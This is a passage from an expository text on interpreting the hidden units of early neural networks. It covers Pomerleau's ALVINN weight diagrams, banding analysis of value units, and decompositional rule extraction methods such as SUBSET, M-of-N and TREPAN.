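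His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. It could learn to drive on a new kind of road in under five minutes by watching a person drive, and it drove at up to 55 miles per hour. One version received a coarse video image through a 30 × 32 grid of 960 inputs and had five hidden units. Its 30 outputs represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right.

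Each hidden unit in that version has 960 incoming weights, almost five times as many as a hidden unit in NETtalk. The weights are still easier to interpret, because a reader can lay them out like the image and look for shapes. NETtalk's inputs have no such arrangement. The letters "m" and "n" are neighbours in the alphabet, but their order has no bearing on how a hidden unit should weight them.

ALVINN's outputs also have an order, so the outgoing weights are as easy to read as the incoming ones. Pomerleau drew both sets for each unit and named three kinds:

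| Roads used in training | What the unit responds to | Steering it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | a road on the left of the image | sharp left |
| Fixed width | a road slightly left or slightly right of centre | slight left or slight right |
| Varying width | the left edge of the road | a wide range of directions |

The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights support the same interpretation. The positive incoming weights form a road-shaped region on the left, and the outgoing weights favour the turn that would bring the van back to the middle of such a road. This is better evidence than most of the shading network's units provided, because their receptive fields suggested a bar and their projective fields suggested a curved surface.

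The training images helped to produce this unit. A human driver seldom lets the road drift far to one side of the image, so images recorded while someone drove would have given the network few examples of what to do when the road was far to the left. Pomerleau therefore added artificially transformed images to the training set.

### Where the road labels fall short

Pomerleau pointed out two details that the label "road on the left" leaves out. The unit has some negative weights in the middle of the road-shaped region, so the borders of the road affect it more than the surface does. He described this as combining two standard image-processing methods, region finding and edge detection. The unit also has some positive weights on the right of the image, so a road slightly right of centre activates it weakly. The unit in turn has weak positive connections to the outputs for a slight right turn.

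The second unit responds clearly to two road positions, and its outgoing weights favour two directions, so the network needs other units to determine which way to turn. Suppose another hidden unit responds to roads that are far left or slightly left, and supports the matching turns. A road slightly left of centre activates both units. The output for a slight left turn then gets support from both, while the outputs for a sharp left and a slight right each get support from only one.

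Pomerleau found that units that detect one, two or three road positions were the most common kind in networks trained on roads of a fixed width. The small hidden layer may be part of the reason, since five units can't provide a separate detector for each of 30 steering directions. The labels for these units are still easy to put into words, but a label that names three road positions is more like a list than a label such as "road on the left".

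### How road width changes the features

The networks developed very different hidden units when Pomerleau trained them on roads of varying width rather than a single width. If all roads are equally wide, a template for the whole road fits well whenever the road is in the right place. That template fits roads of other widths badly, but an edge can look the same whatever the width.

A single edge gives less information about where to steer. Suppose the left edge of a road is at column 10 of the image. If the road is 8 columns wide, its centre is at column 14, and if it is 16 columns wide, its centre is at column 18, so the left-edge unit supports a wide range of directions. Units that detect the right edge narrow the range, because the centre lies halfway between the two edges.

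The weights from the road side of the edge are negative, so the unit responds to roads that are darker than their surroundings. "Left edge of a dark road" is therefore a more accurate label than "left edge". One could test this by showing the network a pale road in the same position, which should activate the unit much less. A dark shadow with an edge in the right place might also activate it.

The unit's large weights from the rightmost column of image inputs did not fit this interpretation, and Pomerleau called them puzzling. He concluded that reading weight diagrams is subjective and can explain only roughly what a hidden unit does.

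Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version of the system on simulated road images and reported that its representation differed dramatically depending on the training conditions. On highways, later networks developed detectors for the painted lane markers. Even a correct interpretation of one network's units may therefore not explain how ALVINN drives in general.

On a 140-metre test road, a network kept the van an average of 6.9 cm from the centre, compared with 5.7 cm for the person who had trained it. Hidden units could make this possible by acting as templates or as edge detectors, so good steering doesn't show whether their labels are right either.

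### Testing a unit with different roads

The three named units were easier to interpret than most. Pomerleau also showed a fourth, which he described as "more typical" and "less obvious". Its weights had enough structure to suggest that it detected some feature, but he could not tell from them exactly how it helped the van follow the road.

He therefore developed a method called sensitivity analysis. *Understanding Neural Network Internal Representations through Hidden Unit Sensitivity Analysis* (Pomerleau and Touretzky, 1993) presented it the following year. The method resembles experiments in which neuroscientists show an animal many images and record which ones make a neuron fire. In a network with one hidden layer, a researcher can also calculate how a hidden unit affects the steering in each situation.

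Measuring the effect matters because a unit's outgoing weights stay the same whatever turns it on. Suppose the "road on the left" unit has a weight of +3 to the sharp left output and +0.5 to the slight right output:

| Position of the road | Activity of the unit | Added to sharp left | Added to slight right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Slightly right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 |

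When the road is slightly to the right, the unit still supports a sharp left turn more than a slight right one. Its weak positive weights on the right of the image therefore make it push the steering slightly in the wrong direction, and the other hidden units have to outweigh this unit. A reader who matched the positive incoming weights on the right with the positive outgoing weights on the right would wrongly conclude that the unit has a second role as a detector of roads on the right.

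## Bands in the activations of value units

Pomerleau's network could steer a van even though he could not explain its more typical hidden units. Psychologists who proposed networks as models of the mind needed an explanation more. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that a network is not a theory of human thinking or even a simulation of a theory. If nobody can work out how a network produces humanlike answers, it only gives psychologists a second thing to explain. He accepted, however, that networks could help researchers develop theories.

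*Connectionism Reconsidered* uses a distinction drawn by Zenon Pylyshyn to explain why matching people's answers isn't enough. Two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs but produce them in different ways are only weakly equivalent. For example, a parity network that counts the inputs that are off is weakly equivalent to one that counts those that are on.

Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, replied that networks can explain behaviour without being theories themselves. He agreed that a network is a poor way to clarify an existing theory, but argued that theories built from connectionism's small set of general principles about learning and representation can explain behaviour, not just describe it. Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, uses as an example the model of reading that Seidenberg built with McClelland. The main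 claims behind it are that readers need no stored representation of each word and that a single process handles regular words, irregular words and nonwords. People can state and test these claims without naming any hidden unit.

This reply works better for claims about behaviour than for claims about representation. Training could produce a hidden unit that activates for only one word, so anyone who says a network has no representations of words needs to examine its hidden units. Michael Dawson's group at the University of Alberta took McCloskey's complaint as a reason to do this, using a kind of unit that is easier to interpret.

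### Units with a bell-shaped response

Dawson and Schopflocher described the value unit in 1992. Unlike a logistic unit, it is active only when its net input is close to one value, μ:

y = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

Here μ serves as the bias, so the net input is just the weighted sum of the inputs. The activity is 1 when the net input equals μ, 0.46 when they differ by 0.5, 0.04 when they differ by 1, and almost zero when they differ by 2.

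A single value unit can replace the whole symmetry network. With weights of 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1 and μ at 0, every symmetric string gives a net input of 0 and an activity of 1. Any other string gives a net input at least 1 away from 0, so the activity is at most about 0.04. A single value unit can also compute XOR, with two weights of 1 and μ at 1.

Ordinary backpropagation has trouble training value units because the curve is almost flat away from μ. Suppose an output unit should give 1 but its net input is 2 above μ. Its activity is 0.0000035, so the error is about as large as it can be, yet the gradient with respect to the net input is only 0.00004. Dawson and Schopflocher added a second term to the error:

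E = ½ Σ (y − d)² + ½ Σ d(net − μ)²

The desired output d is 0 or 1, so the new term applies only when an output unit should be on. Its gradient in the example is 2, large enough to pull the net input back towards μ. When the unit should be off, the net input can lie anywhere outside the bell curve.

Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, report that value units learn some difficult tasks faster than standard units and generalize better. They also found value units very easy to interpret because of a pattern in the hidden units' activations.

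### Making and reading a density plot

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues described these bands in 1995, in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. After training a network, they froze its weights, presented every training pattern again and recorded each hidden unit's activity. They then drew a jittered density plot for each unit, with one dot for each pattern. A dot's horizontal position shows the unit's activity, and its vertical position is random, to keep dots with similar activities from covering one another. If the activities cluster around a few values, the dots form vertical stripes, or bands.

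Suppose a value unit has three on/off inputs with weights of 3, −3 and 0.5, and μ is 0. The table compares its activity with that of a logistic unit with the same weights and no bias.

| First two inputs | Third input | Net input | Value unit | Logistic unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on or both off | off | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Both on or both off | on | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Only the first on | off | 3 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
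| Only the first on | on | 3.5 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Only the second on | off | −3 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Only the second on | on | −2.5 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The value unit has three widely separated bands. Patterns whose first two inputs differ all fall at zero, while the logistic unit puts them at opposite ends of its range, depending on which input is on. The value unit is active only when both inputs are on, so that their weights of 3 and −3 cancel, or when both are off. High activity therefore indicates that the two inputs match.

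Net inputs equally far above and below μ give the same activity, so the activity doesn't show which side of μ the net input was on. *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, a page of software documentation, explains that a density plot can also show net inputs. In this example, a density plot of net inputs would separate "only the first on" from "only the second on".

The researcher picks out the bands by eye, then looks for properties that every pattern in a band shares. Berkeley and colleagues called these properties definite features and defined two kinds. A unary definite feature is an input with the same value throughout the band, and a binary one is a pair of inputs that always match or always differ. In the example, the band at 0.46 has a unary feature, since the third input is always on, and a binary feature, since the first two inputs always match.

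Simple statistics are enough to find definite features. Gunay (2000) explains that an input's mean is easy to interpret when it is 0 or 1, but less useful when it falls in between. A correlation of 1 or −1 identifies a pair of inputs that always match or always differ.

### A network that judges arguments

Berkeley and colleagues applied the method to a logic task from the first edition of Bechtel and Abrahamsen's *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002), published in 1991. The network receives a short argument and has to identify its type and whether it is valid. These are examples of valid arguments:

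| Type | First premise | Second premise | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If A then B | A | B |
| Modus tollens | If A then C | not C | not A |
| Alternative syllogism | D or A | not D | A |
| Disjunctive syllogism | not both C and D | C | not D |

In the last two types, the second premise can also be about the second letter and the conclusion about the first. The arguments use four letters, each of which may be negated. The training set contained 576 arguments, and the network had 14 inputs, ten hidden value units and three outputs.

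Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, gives the details for two hidden units. Unit 8 is the easier to name. It has three bands of 192 arguments each:

| Band of unit 8 | Mean activity | Feature shared by the whole band |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | the connective is "or" |
| B | 0.11 | the connective is "if … then" |
| C | 0.82 | the connective is "not both … and" |

Each connective appears in only one band, so "connective detector" describes the unit exactly. Someone who counted any activity below 0.5 as off would call it a "not both" detector and miss the difference between the bands at 0.03 and 0.11. Because those bands are so close, the label depends on separating them cleanly, which Berkeley reports was possible.

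Unit 8 was not typical. For many of the other units, Berkeley and colleagues could describe the bands but could not easily find a label for the whole unit, as with unit 3:

| Band of unit 3 | Arguments | Median activity | Features shared by the whole band |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | none |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | the two listed for band C; the connective is "or"; the first letter is negated; the second premise and the conclusion are not |
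| C | 86 | 0.99 | the conclusion repeats the first letter; the second premise repeats the second letter |

(The counts add up to 554, so the table leaves out 22 arguments.)

The arguments in band C share an arrangement of letters, which is also that of a valid modus tollens argument, such as "If A then C; not C; therefore not A". Band B adds conditions about negation and the connective, while band A has no definite features. Berkeley and colleagues often found such a band near zero, and concluded that it contained everything the unit's other bands were not sensitive to.

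The label for band C is still less accurate than it looks, because all 12 arguments in band B have the same arrangement of letters as those in band C. The arrangement is necessary for band C but not sufficient, much as NETtalk's vowel unit could respond only to vowels without responding to all of them. To find out how well a label predicts a unit's activity, a researcher also has to count the patterns outside the band that fit the label.

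### The network's version of modus ponens

The bands of several units together can describe a whole type of argument. Every valid modus ponens argument put the ten hidden units into the same combination of bands. Berkeley lists the features associated with this combination alongside the conditions of the textbook rule:

| Condition | Textbook rule | Network |
|---|---|---|
| The connective is "if … then" | yes | yes |
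| The second premise repeats the first letter | yes | yes |
| The conclusion repeats the second letter | yes | yes |
| The first letter is negated in both premises or in neither | yes | yes |
| The second letter is negated in both the first premise and the conclusion or in neither | yes | no |

Berkeley attributes the missing condition to the restricted training set, which the network could classify without it. The analysis therefore predicts that the network might accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B", which is invalid but meets all the network's conditions. The prediction is uncertain because the hidden units' activations are computed from the input and the weights, not from the list of shared features, and a new argument could produce activations outside the usual bands. Presenting this argument to the network would test the interpretation much more strongly than explaining the arguments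 used to find the bands.

### When the search for shared features fails

A band can have an exact description even if it has no definite features. Suppose a value unit has three inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, and μ is 1. Its activity is 0.04 when no input is on, 1.00 when two are on, and 0.46 when either one or three are on. The band at 0.46 therefore contains exactly the patterns with an odd number of active inputs (100, 010, 001 and 111). A search for unary and binary features would find nothing in this band, because each input is on in half of the patterns and the correlation between any two inputs is zero.

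The opposite mistake is likely in very small bands. If 14 inputs are independent and each is on half the time, each has a 1 in 4 chance of being constant over three patterns. A band of three patterns would have an average of 3.5 unary features by chance. For a band of 12 patterns, like band B of unit 3, the average is only 0.007. Real inputs are rarely independent, so these figures are a rough guide.

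### Mushrooms and chords

Dawson and Medler trained a network to classify mushrooms as edible or inedible, using 8,124 descriptions that covered 23 kinds of mushroom. The network had four hidden value units and one output. After 108 sweeps, it classified every description correctly. They used the whole data set for training, so this result doesn't show how well the network would classify new mushrooms.

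Of the 4,208 descriptions of edible mushrooms, 4,064 left all four hidden units in their lowest band. The network classified these mushrooms as edible because its hidden units detected no sign of poison. In two of the units, the higher bands indicated poison. All the mushrooms in the two higher bands of unit 1 had a foul odour, and all those in the two higher bands of unit 3 were inedible.

Identifying the other 144 edible descriptions required two units together. Unit 2 was highly active for several groups of related mushrooms, some edible and some poisonous, so its activity alone could show how the mushrooms were related but not which were safe to eat. Unit 0 was active for mushrooms that smelled of almond or anise, which are edible, and for some edible ones with no odour. Three combinations of high bands in the two units contained only edible mushrooms, and each accounted for 48 descriptions.

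Some of the descriptions are too long to work as names. The one for band H of unit 2 lists free gills, narrow gills, a tapering stalk, a white veil, one ring and several other properties, then adds rules about how odour depends on bruising and how spore colour depends on odour. Free gills and a white veil also appear in the description of two bands of unit 3, so they may be common in the data set. A property that most mushrooms share is weak evidence about what a band represents. Comparing how often each feature occurs inside and outside the band would shorten the list.

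Dawson and colleagues later used value units for musical tasks, including classifying chords. Some hidden units in the chord networks had the same weight for notes a major third apart, such as C, E and G sharp, making those notes equivalent as inputs. This grouping is easy to describe, although it differs from the usual way of naming chords. The evidence for it comes from the incoming weights, so it does not depend on where a researcher draws the edges of a band.

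### Does the activation function create the bands?

Dawson and Medler say that Berkeley and colleagues did not find banding to be typical of networks with logistic units. The shape of the activation function may partly explain this. A logistic unit has an activity between 0.1 and 0.9 over a range of net inputs 4.4 wide, while a value unit has such activities over two ranges with a combined width of about 1.3. With weights of the same size, fewer patterns are therefore likely to give a value unit these intermediate activities, which would fill the gaps between bands. The difference is one of degree, since weights about three times as large would narrow the logistic unit's range to the same total width.

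Logistic units can also have bands. In the symmetry network, unit A's activities form three bands, and the middle one contains all the symmetric strings and no others. In that band, inputs 1 and 6 always match, as do inputs 2 and 5, and inputs 3 and 4, and these three binary features together define symmetry. The top and bottom bands have no definite features. Unit A was hard to name from its highest activities, but its middle band can be named exactly, although a reader who sorted activities into on and off would count that band as off.

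In 2004, Berkeley and Gunay applied banding analysis to trained networks of sigmoid units. The method needs only recorded activities that form separate clusters, so it is not limited to value units. The symmetry network is too unusual to show how often ordinary training produces clear bands in logistic units.

The bell curve produces bands only with suitable weights. In a value-unit network that Piercey and Dawson trained on family relationships, the starting weights and biases lay between −0.1 and 0.1. Weights this small keep the net input near zero, so most activities in an untrained hidden unit would be above 0.75, with no large gaps between them. The separate bands appeared only after training. Learning may not account for all of this structure, however, because larger random weights might also produce bands when each input is either on or off. A useful control would be to shuffle each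 hidden unit's trained weights among its inputs and see whether bands with definite features remain.

### Are bands symbols?

Paul Smolensky argued in 1988 that networks work at a "subsymbolic" level. On his account, a traditional program might use one symbol for a concept, while a network represents it by the activities of many units, which he called subsymbols. Berkeley thought the logic network made this difference look smaller. Each dot in unit 8's density plot is the activity of a single unit, yet it stands for a particular connective.

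Whether unit 8's activities count as symbols depends on the definition. Vera and Simon required only that a symbol stand for something, which these activities do. Touretzky and Pomerleau also required symbols to have "combinatorial power", and Berkeley accepted that the activities do not meet this condition. He therefore claimed only a prima facie case for treating networks as symbolic systems, provided that Vera and Simon's broader definition is right.

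Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, called this conclusion premature, although Dawson had helped to develop the method. They objected that bands are rarely as easy to name as those in the logic network, and that even when every band has a name, the network does not combine the named features by symbolic operations.

Their evidence came from a variation of Hinton's family-trees task, with six families and 312 questions. Unlike Hinton, they gave the network each person's family, sex and generation as separate parts of the input code, so it is less surprising that these properties appeared in the hidden layer. Two of the six hidden units represented the family. One of them had six bands, each containing all 52 questions about a single family.

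The other four hidden units had bands that covered groups of questions, and Piercey and Dawson argued that the network identifies a person by combining them. They called this coarse coding: each unit responds to a broad range of cases, but the overlap between several units is precise. The question about Victoria's father produces these bands:

| Hidden unit | Questions that share the band |
|---|---|
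| 1 | 156 of the 312 questions, none of them about aunts or uncles |
| 2 | Victoria's mother or father, and the same questions about her counterparts |
| 3 | the mother or father of a second-generation person in Victoria's position, or the husband or wife of a first-generation person in the same position |
| 5 | nephew, uncle, brother, father, son or husband |

Only "father of Victoria", or of one of her counterparts, fits all four descriptions. The two family units determine which family the answer belongs to.

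Looking for a separate name for every band can hide a simple name for a group of bands, as it does for unit 5. The band in the table contains all 156 questions with a male answer, and the unit's other eight bands contain only questions with a female answer. "Sex of the answer" therefore describes the main division exactly, as it did for one of Hinton's relationship units. The label leaves out further distinctions among the eight female bands, such as whether the question is about an aunt.

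Piercey and Dawson's objection about symbolic operations still applies to a unit this clear. The output units add up weighted activities and pass the sums through a bell curve, rather than applying a rule to the names a researcher gave the bands. The difference matters in the logic network because modus ponens applies to any sentences put in place of A and B, but the network has only 14 inputs, two of which encode the connective. If the other 12 are divided equally among the four places for letters, each place has three inputs and therefore eight possible codes. Four letters and their negations use all eight, so the network cannot represent an argument about a fifth letter without new inputs and new weights.

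## Extracting rules from individual units and their weights

Dawson's group described value units by finding what the input patterns in each band had in common. Other researchers used the weights of logistic units to write an if–then rule for the inputs that turn each unit on, then joined the rules layer by layer. The goal of this approach, known as decompositional rule extraction, is to describe the whole network in a form that a person can check line by line.

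The XOR network with one hidden unit shows how the joining works. Its weights, worked through earlier, give two rules:

- If neither input is on, the hidden unit is on.
- If the hidden unit is off and at most one input is on, the output is on.

Substituting the first rule into the second gives "at least one input is on, and at most one is on", which is XOR.

The rules are this simple only because they treat every unit as fully on or off. Each connection then contributes either its whole weight or nothing, so the weights and the bias alone determine the rule.

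### Searching for sets of weights

The most direct way to find a unit's rule is to look for sets of inputs that are enough to turn it on, whatever the values of the other inputs. Saito and Nakano used such a search on a medical diagnosis network in 1988, and Fu published another in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (1991). In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993), Towell and Shavlik describe SUBSET, a version they wrote to compare with a method of their own.

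Suppose a unit has five on/off inputs:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | −6.0 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

The unit comes on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 9. SUBSET finds its rules in four steps:

1. Find sets of positively weighted inputs that add up to more than 9. There are eight: A and B, A and C, B and C, all three together, and each of these four sets with E added.
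2. For each set, find the negatively weighted inputs that could turn the unit off again. A and B exceed 9 by 3.1, so D can cancel them. A, B and C exceed it by 9, so D cannot.
3. Write a rule for each set, such as "A and B and not D".
4. Delete every rule that a more general one covers. "A and B and E and not D" adds nothing to the rule in step 3.

Four rules remain: "A and B and not D", "A and C and not D", "B and C and not D", and "A and B and C".

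For each of the five inputs, a rule could require it to be on, require it to be off, or ignore it, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. But turning on an input with a positive weight can only help turn the unit on, so no rule needs that input to be off, and the reverse holds for negative weights. This leaves two options for each input and 2⁵ = 32 candidate rules. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ candidates, which is more than a million for 20 inputs and about 4 × 10⁶⁸ for a unit connected to all 228 inputs of one of Towell and Shavlik's networks.

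A program can skip most of the candidates. Once the search has left out A and B, for example, the remaining positive weights total only 6.7, so no set made from C and E alone is worth trying. SUBSET uses this shortcut, called branch and bound, and also limits how many sets it collects for each unit.

Saito and Nakano instead limited each rule to four conditions. With 20 inputs, that reduces the number of sets to 6,195, but a unit that needs five active inputs gets no rule. According to Towell and Shavlik, the limit still left more than 400 rules for one of the network's 23 outputs.

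Even a perfect search can't always produce a short list of rules. If a unit has 20 equal weights and comes on when more than half of its inputs are on, it needs a separate rule for every set of 11 inputs, and there are 167,960 such sets.

Fu's KT algorithm can also produce disconfirming rules, which give conditions that rule a conclusion out. The unit in the table has six of these, because any two of "not A", "not B", "not C" and "D" keep it off. Disconfirming rules are useful when the search is incomplete, because an input that fits none of the rules found for turning the unit on might still fit one that the search missed. If the input fits a disconfirming rule, the unit is off. Fu tested KT on a network for detecting wind shear with infrared sensors.

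### M-of-N rules

The four rules for the example unit are equivalent to one condition, that at least three of "A", "B", "C" and "not D" are true. Towell and Shavlik noticed such patterns in SUBSET's output and designed an algorithm to look for them directly, which they first published in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991). An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold. It is an "and" rule when M equals N and an "or" rule when M is 1.

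The algorithm treats inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. On the same unit, it works as follows:

1. Group similar weights. The program keeps merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. A, B and C form one group, while D and E are each on their own.
2. Give every weight in a group the group's average. A, B and C all get 6.0.
3. Drop groups that cannot matter. Without E, the possible totals are −6, 0, 6, 12 and 18. Adding 0.8 never moves a total past 9, so E goes.
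4. Refit the biases. The program freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, with a steeper activation function that makes units behave more like switches. Here the bias can stay at −9.
5. Write the rule with its weights: the unit is on if 6.0 times the number of active inputs among A, B and C, minus 6.0 if D is on, is more than 9.
6. Remove the weights where possible. The rule becomes "at least two of A, B and C, and not D" or "A and B and C", and a reader can combine these into "at least three of A, B, C and not D".

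If the last step would replace one rule with more than five, the program keeps the weighted version. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the program's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections into a unit, while SUBSET's grows exponentially.

Step 3 also has a less strict test. The program runs through the training examples and drops any group whose removal never changes whether the unit is on or off. This shortens the rules, but it also drops groups that matter only for inputs missing from the training set, so the rules can be wrong for those inputs.

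In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* (1994), Alexander and Mozer used a different method to extract the same kind of rule. They worked out the ideal set of weights for each M-of-N rule and called this set a template. Each condition has a weight of p, or −p if it is negated, and all other inputs have a weight of 0. The bias is (0.5 + q − M)p, where q is the number of negated conditions. For "at least three of A, B, C and not D" with p = 6, the weights are 6, 6, 6, −6 and 0, and the bias is −9. These values are very close to those of the example unit.

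The number of possible M-of-N rules also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but a program doesn't have to compare the unit with every template. The best template with four conditions, for instance, uses the four largest weights, so the program has to consider only one set of inputs for each number of conditions. The distance between the trained weights and the best template also shows how closely an M-of-N rule can fit the unit.

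### Units that start with names

A rule such as "if at least three of A, B, C and not D, then hidden unit 7" is not very informative when nobody knows what hidden unit 7 stands for. Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by building their networks from existing rules with a program called KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks). Craven and Shavlik found these knowledge-based networks easier to interpret from pictures.

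One of their examples starts with four rules: A follows from B and C, B follows from "not H", B also follows from "G and not F", and C follows from I and J. KBANN creates a unit for each of A, B and C, and an extra unit for each of the two ways of reaching B. It gives large weights to connections that match the rules. For C, weights of 4 from I and J and a bias of −6 would give a net input of 2 when both are on and −2 when only one is. KBANN also adds connections with small weights from other inputs, in case the rules left something out. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

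Backpropagation then corrects the weights, and rule extraction shows how each definition has changed. If the extracted rule for C still requires I and J but has gained a third condition, a reader can see what the network learned. This works only if the unit labeled C still represents C. Towell and Shavlik found that meanings were usually stable in their trained networks, but they warned of large shifts when the original rules lack a concept that the task requires. The network then changes an existing unit to represent the missing concept, which makes the unit's old label misleading.

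### Promoters and splice junctions

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems from molecular biology. DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, G, T and C. Promoters are short stretches of DNA where a protein binds to start the expression of a gene. Splice junctions are boundaries between the parts of a sequence that a cell keeps when it makes a protein and the parts it cuts out.

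| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each sequence | 57 nucleotides | 60 nucleotides |
| Examples | 106, half of them promoters | 1,000, chosen from 3,190 |
| Starting rules | 14 | 21 |
| Accuracy of the starting rules | 50% | 61% |
| Rules extracted by SUBSET | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in SUBSET's rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |

The starting rules came from the biological literature and were far too strict. The promoter rules classified all 106 examples as non-promoters, which was correct for only half of them.

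The M-of-N rules extracted from trained promoter networks classified new examples about as well as the networks themselves, and significantly better than the SUBSET rules. They also beat three programs that learned or revised rules without a neural network. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules, the networks and two of those programs did not differ significantly, while the SUBSET rules did much worse. The third program could not run on this problem.

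The M-of-N rule sets were also far smaller. For promoters, Towell and Shavlik printed a set of nine rules from a network with 3,000 connections. When they limited SUBSET to about three dozen rules from the same network, the rules were only 75% accurate.

One of the nine rules defines a binding site called minus-10. It has a threshold of 10 and is easiest to understand as a table of points for four positions:

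| Position | Adds 3.8 | Adds 3.0 | Subtracts 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T | G | A |
| Second | A | | |
| Third | A | C | T |
| Fourth | T | | |

A full match with T, A, A and T scores 15.2. If only the second position is wrong, the score is 11.4 and the rule still fires. If the first position has an A, the score falls to 8.4 and the rule doesn't fire. The original biological rules required every listed nucleotide to match, but the network learned to tolerate some mismatches.

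Biologists already used tables like this one, known as weight matrices. "Minus-10 site" is therefore a well-supported name for the unit, and an expert can compare the details with what is known about these sites. The rule is still a weighted sum with a threshold, not a verbal definition, but extraction made it easier to read by reducing its many different weights to three.

The network also learned to ignore a group of starting rules about the twist of the DNA helix. One of the other programs dropped the same rules, and Towell and Shavlik took this as evidence that the twist matters less than biologists had thought. The agreement makes it less likely that rule extraction caused the omission, but both programs learned from the same small collection of promoters, so both results could reflect its biases.

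### Fidelity and accuracy

A rule set can be accurate without describing the network it came from. Fidelity measures how often the rules and the network give the same answer. Towell and Shavlik reported it for the training examples, and also separately for the examples the network got right and wrong:

| Task and method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
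| Promoters, M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The 99% seems slightly too high, since a mixture of 98% and 10% cannot be more than 98%.)

The last column shows that the rules predict the network's mistakes poorly. When the promoter network misclassified a training example, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10% of the time. Such mistakes were rare, so these percentages are based on few cases, but all four are low. High overall fidelity mainly reflects the examples that both the network and the rules get right.

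An artificial task whose correct rules were known gave the same result. The MONKS problems describe 432 figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. In the second problem, the answer is yes when exactly two of six conditions hold, which takes 15 ordinary rules with six conditions each to express. Towell and Shavlik built networks from faulty versions of the correct rules, trained them on part of the data and extracted new rules. For the first problem, the M-of-N method recovered the correct rules in four out of five versions. For the second, networks built from seven of the 15 faulty versions could not learn the task, but the method recovered the correct rules from the other eight.

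In nearly every version that the networks could learn, the extracted rules became completely correct with fewer training examples than the network needed. Towell and Shavlik explained that small, misleading weights caused the network's remaining errors and that extraction removed those weights. This is an advantage for someone who wants good rules, but rules that are right where the network is wrong are unfaithful to it, so they can't be used to predict or explain its errors.

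### Querying the whole network

By 1995, there were enough methods to need a classification. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, provided the one that researchers still use. It compares methods by the kind of rules they produce, the quality of those rules (including accuracy, fidelity and how easy they are to understand), and "translucency", the extent to which a method uses the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods analyse individual units, pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, and eclectic methods combine the two.

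TREPAN is the best-known pedagogical method. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) describe it as an algorithm that runs a network on chosen inputs and uses the outputs to grow a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of questions about the input, where each answer leads to another question or to a conclusion. They report that the trees had high fidelity and were accurate and easy to understand.

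TREPAN needs only a network's outputs, so it doesn't require hidden units to have activations near 0 or 1, weights that form groups, or roles that anyone can name. For the same reason, its trees are not evidence about any single unit. For example, an XOR network whose hidden unit detects that neither input is on gives the same outputs as one whose hidden unit detects that both are on, so a perfect tree would be the same for each network, but decompositional rules would differ.

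Saito and Nakano's method falls between these approaches. Its search resembles SUBSET's, but Saito and Nakano had no names for the hidden units, so they wrote rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

### Assumptions that ordinary networks break

Towell and Shavlik said in 1991 that their method was limited to knowledge-based networks because randomly configured ones violate its assumptions. Several networks described earlier illustrate the problem.

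Hidden units often have intermediate activities that later layers need. In Bland's XOR network, for example, the activity of one hidden unit never rises above 0.38, so rule extraction would treat that unit as always off. The remaining rules would compute "not both", which disagrees with the network on one of the four possible inputs.

Even the unit that Towell and Shavlik chose to illustrate their method is not clearly on or off. After averaging, it has three weights of 6.1, four of 1.1 and a bias of −10.9, and the extracted rule turns it on when at least two of the three strong inputs are on. On the ordinary logistic curve, one strong input and all four weak ones give a net input of −0.4 and an activity of 0.40, which the rule treats as 0. Two strong inputs alone give 0.79, which it treats as 1. A curve five times as steep would give 0.12 and 0.998, which is why the method retrains the biases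 with a steeper curve. The rules then describe this modified network, and describe the original only as far as the two agree.

The weights may not form useful groups either. In the two-unit symmetry detector, each of the six weights into a hidden unit would end up in its own group, so the "rule" would be the original weighted sum. M-of-N extraction cannot shorten this sum because the unit relies on the differences between its weights. Weight decay can remove useless weights, but it would not make these six equal.

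The assumption that hidden units have labels is the hardest to satisfy in a network that starts from random weights, because its hidden units start without any. The method can still give an exact condition for each unit, but a person has to find a name for it.

Accurate rules for single units may also explain very little when a network has many spare units. Bullinaria, in *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks*, describes a reading-aloud network with 300 hidden units, about ten times as many as it needed. He chose 300 so that removing any one unit would have very little effect. Even a perfect rule for one of these units could therefore explain almost nothing about how the network pronounces a word.

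### How hard it is to check a rule

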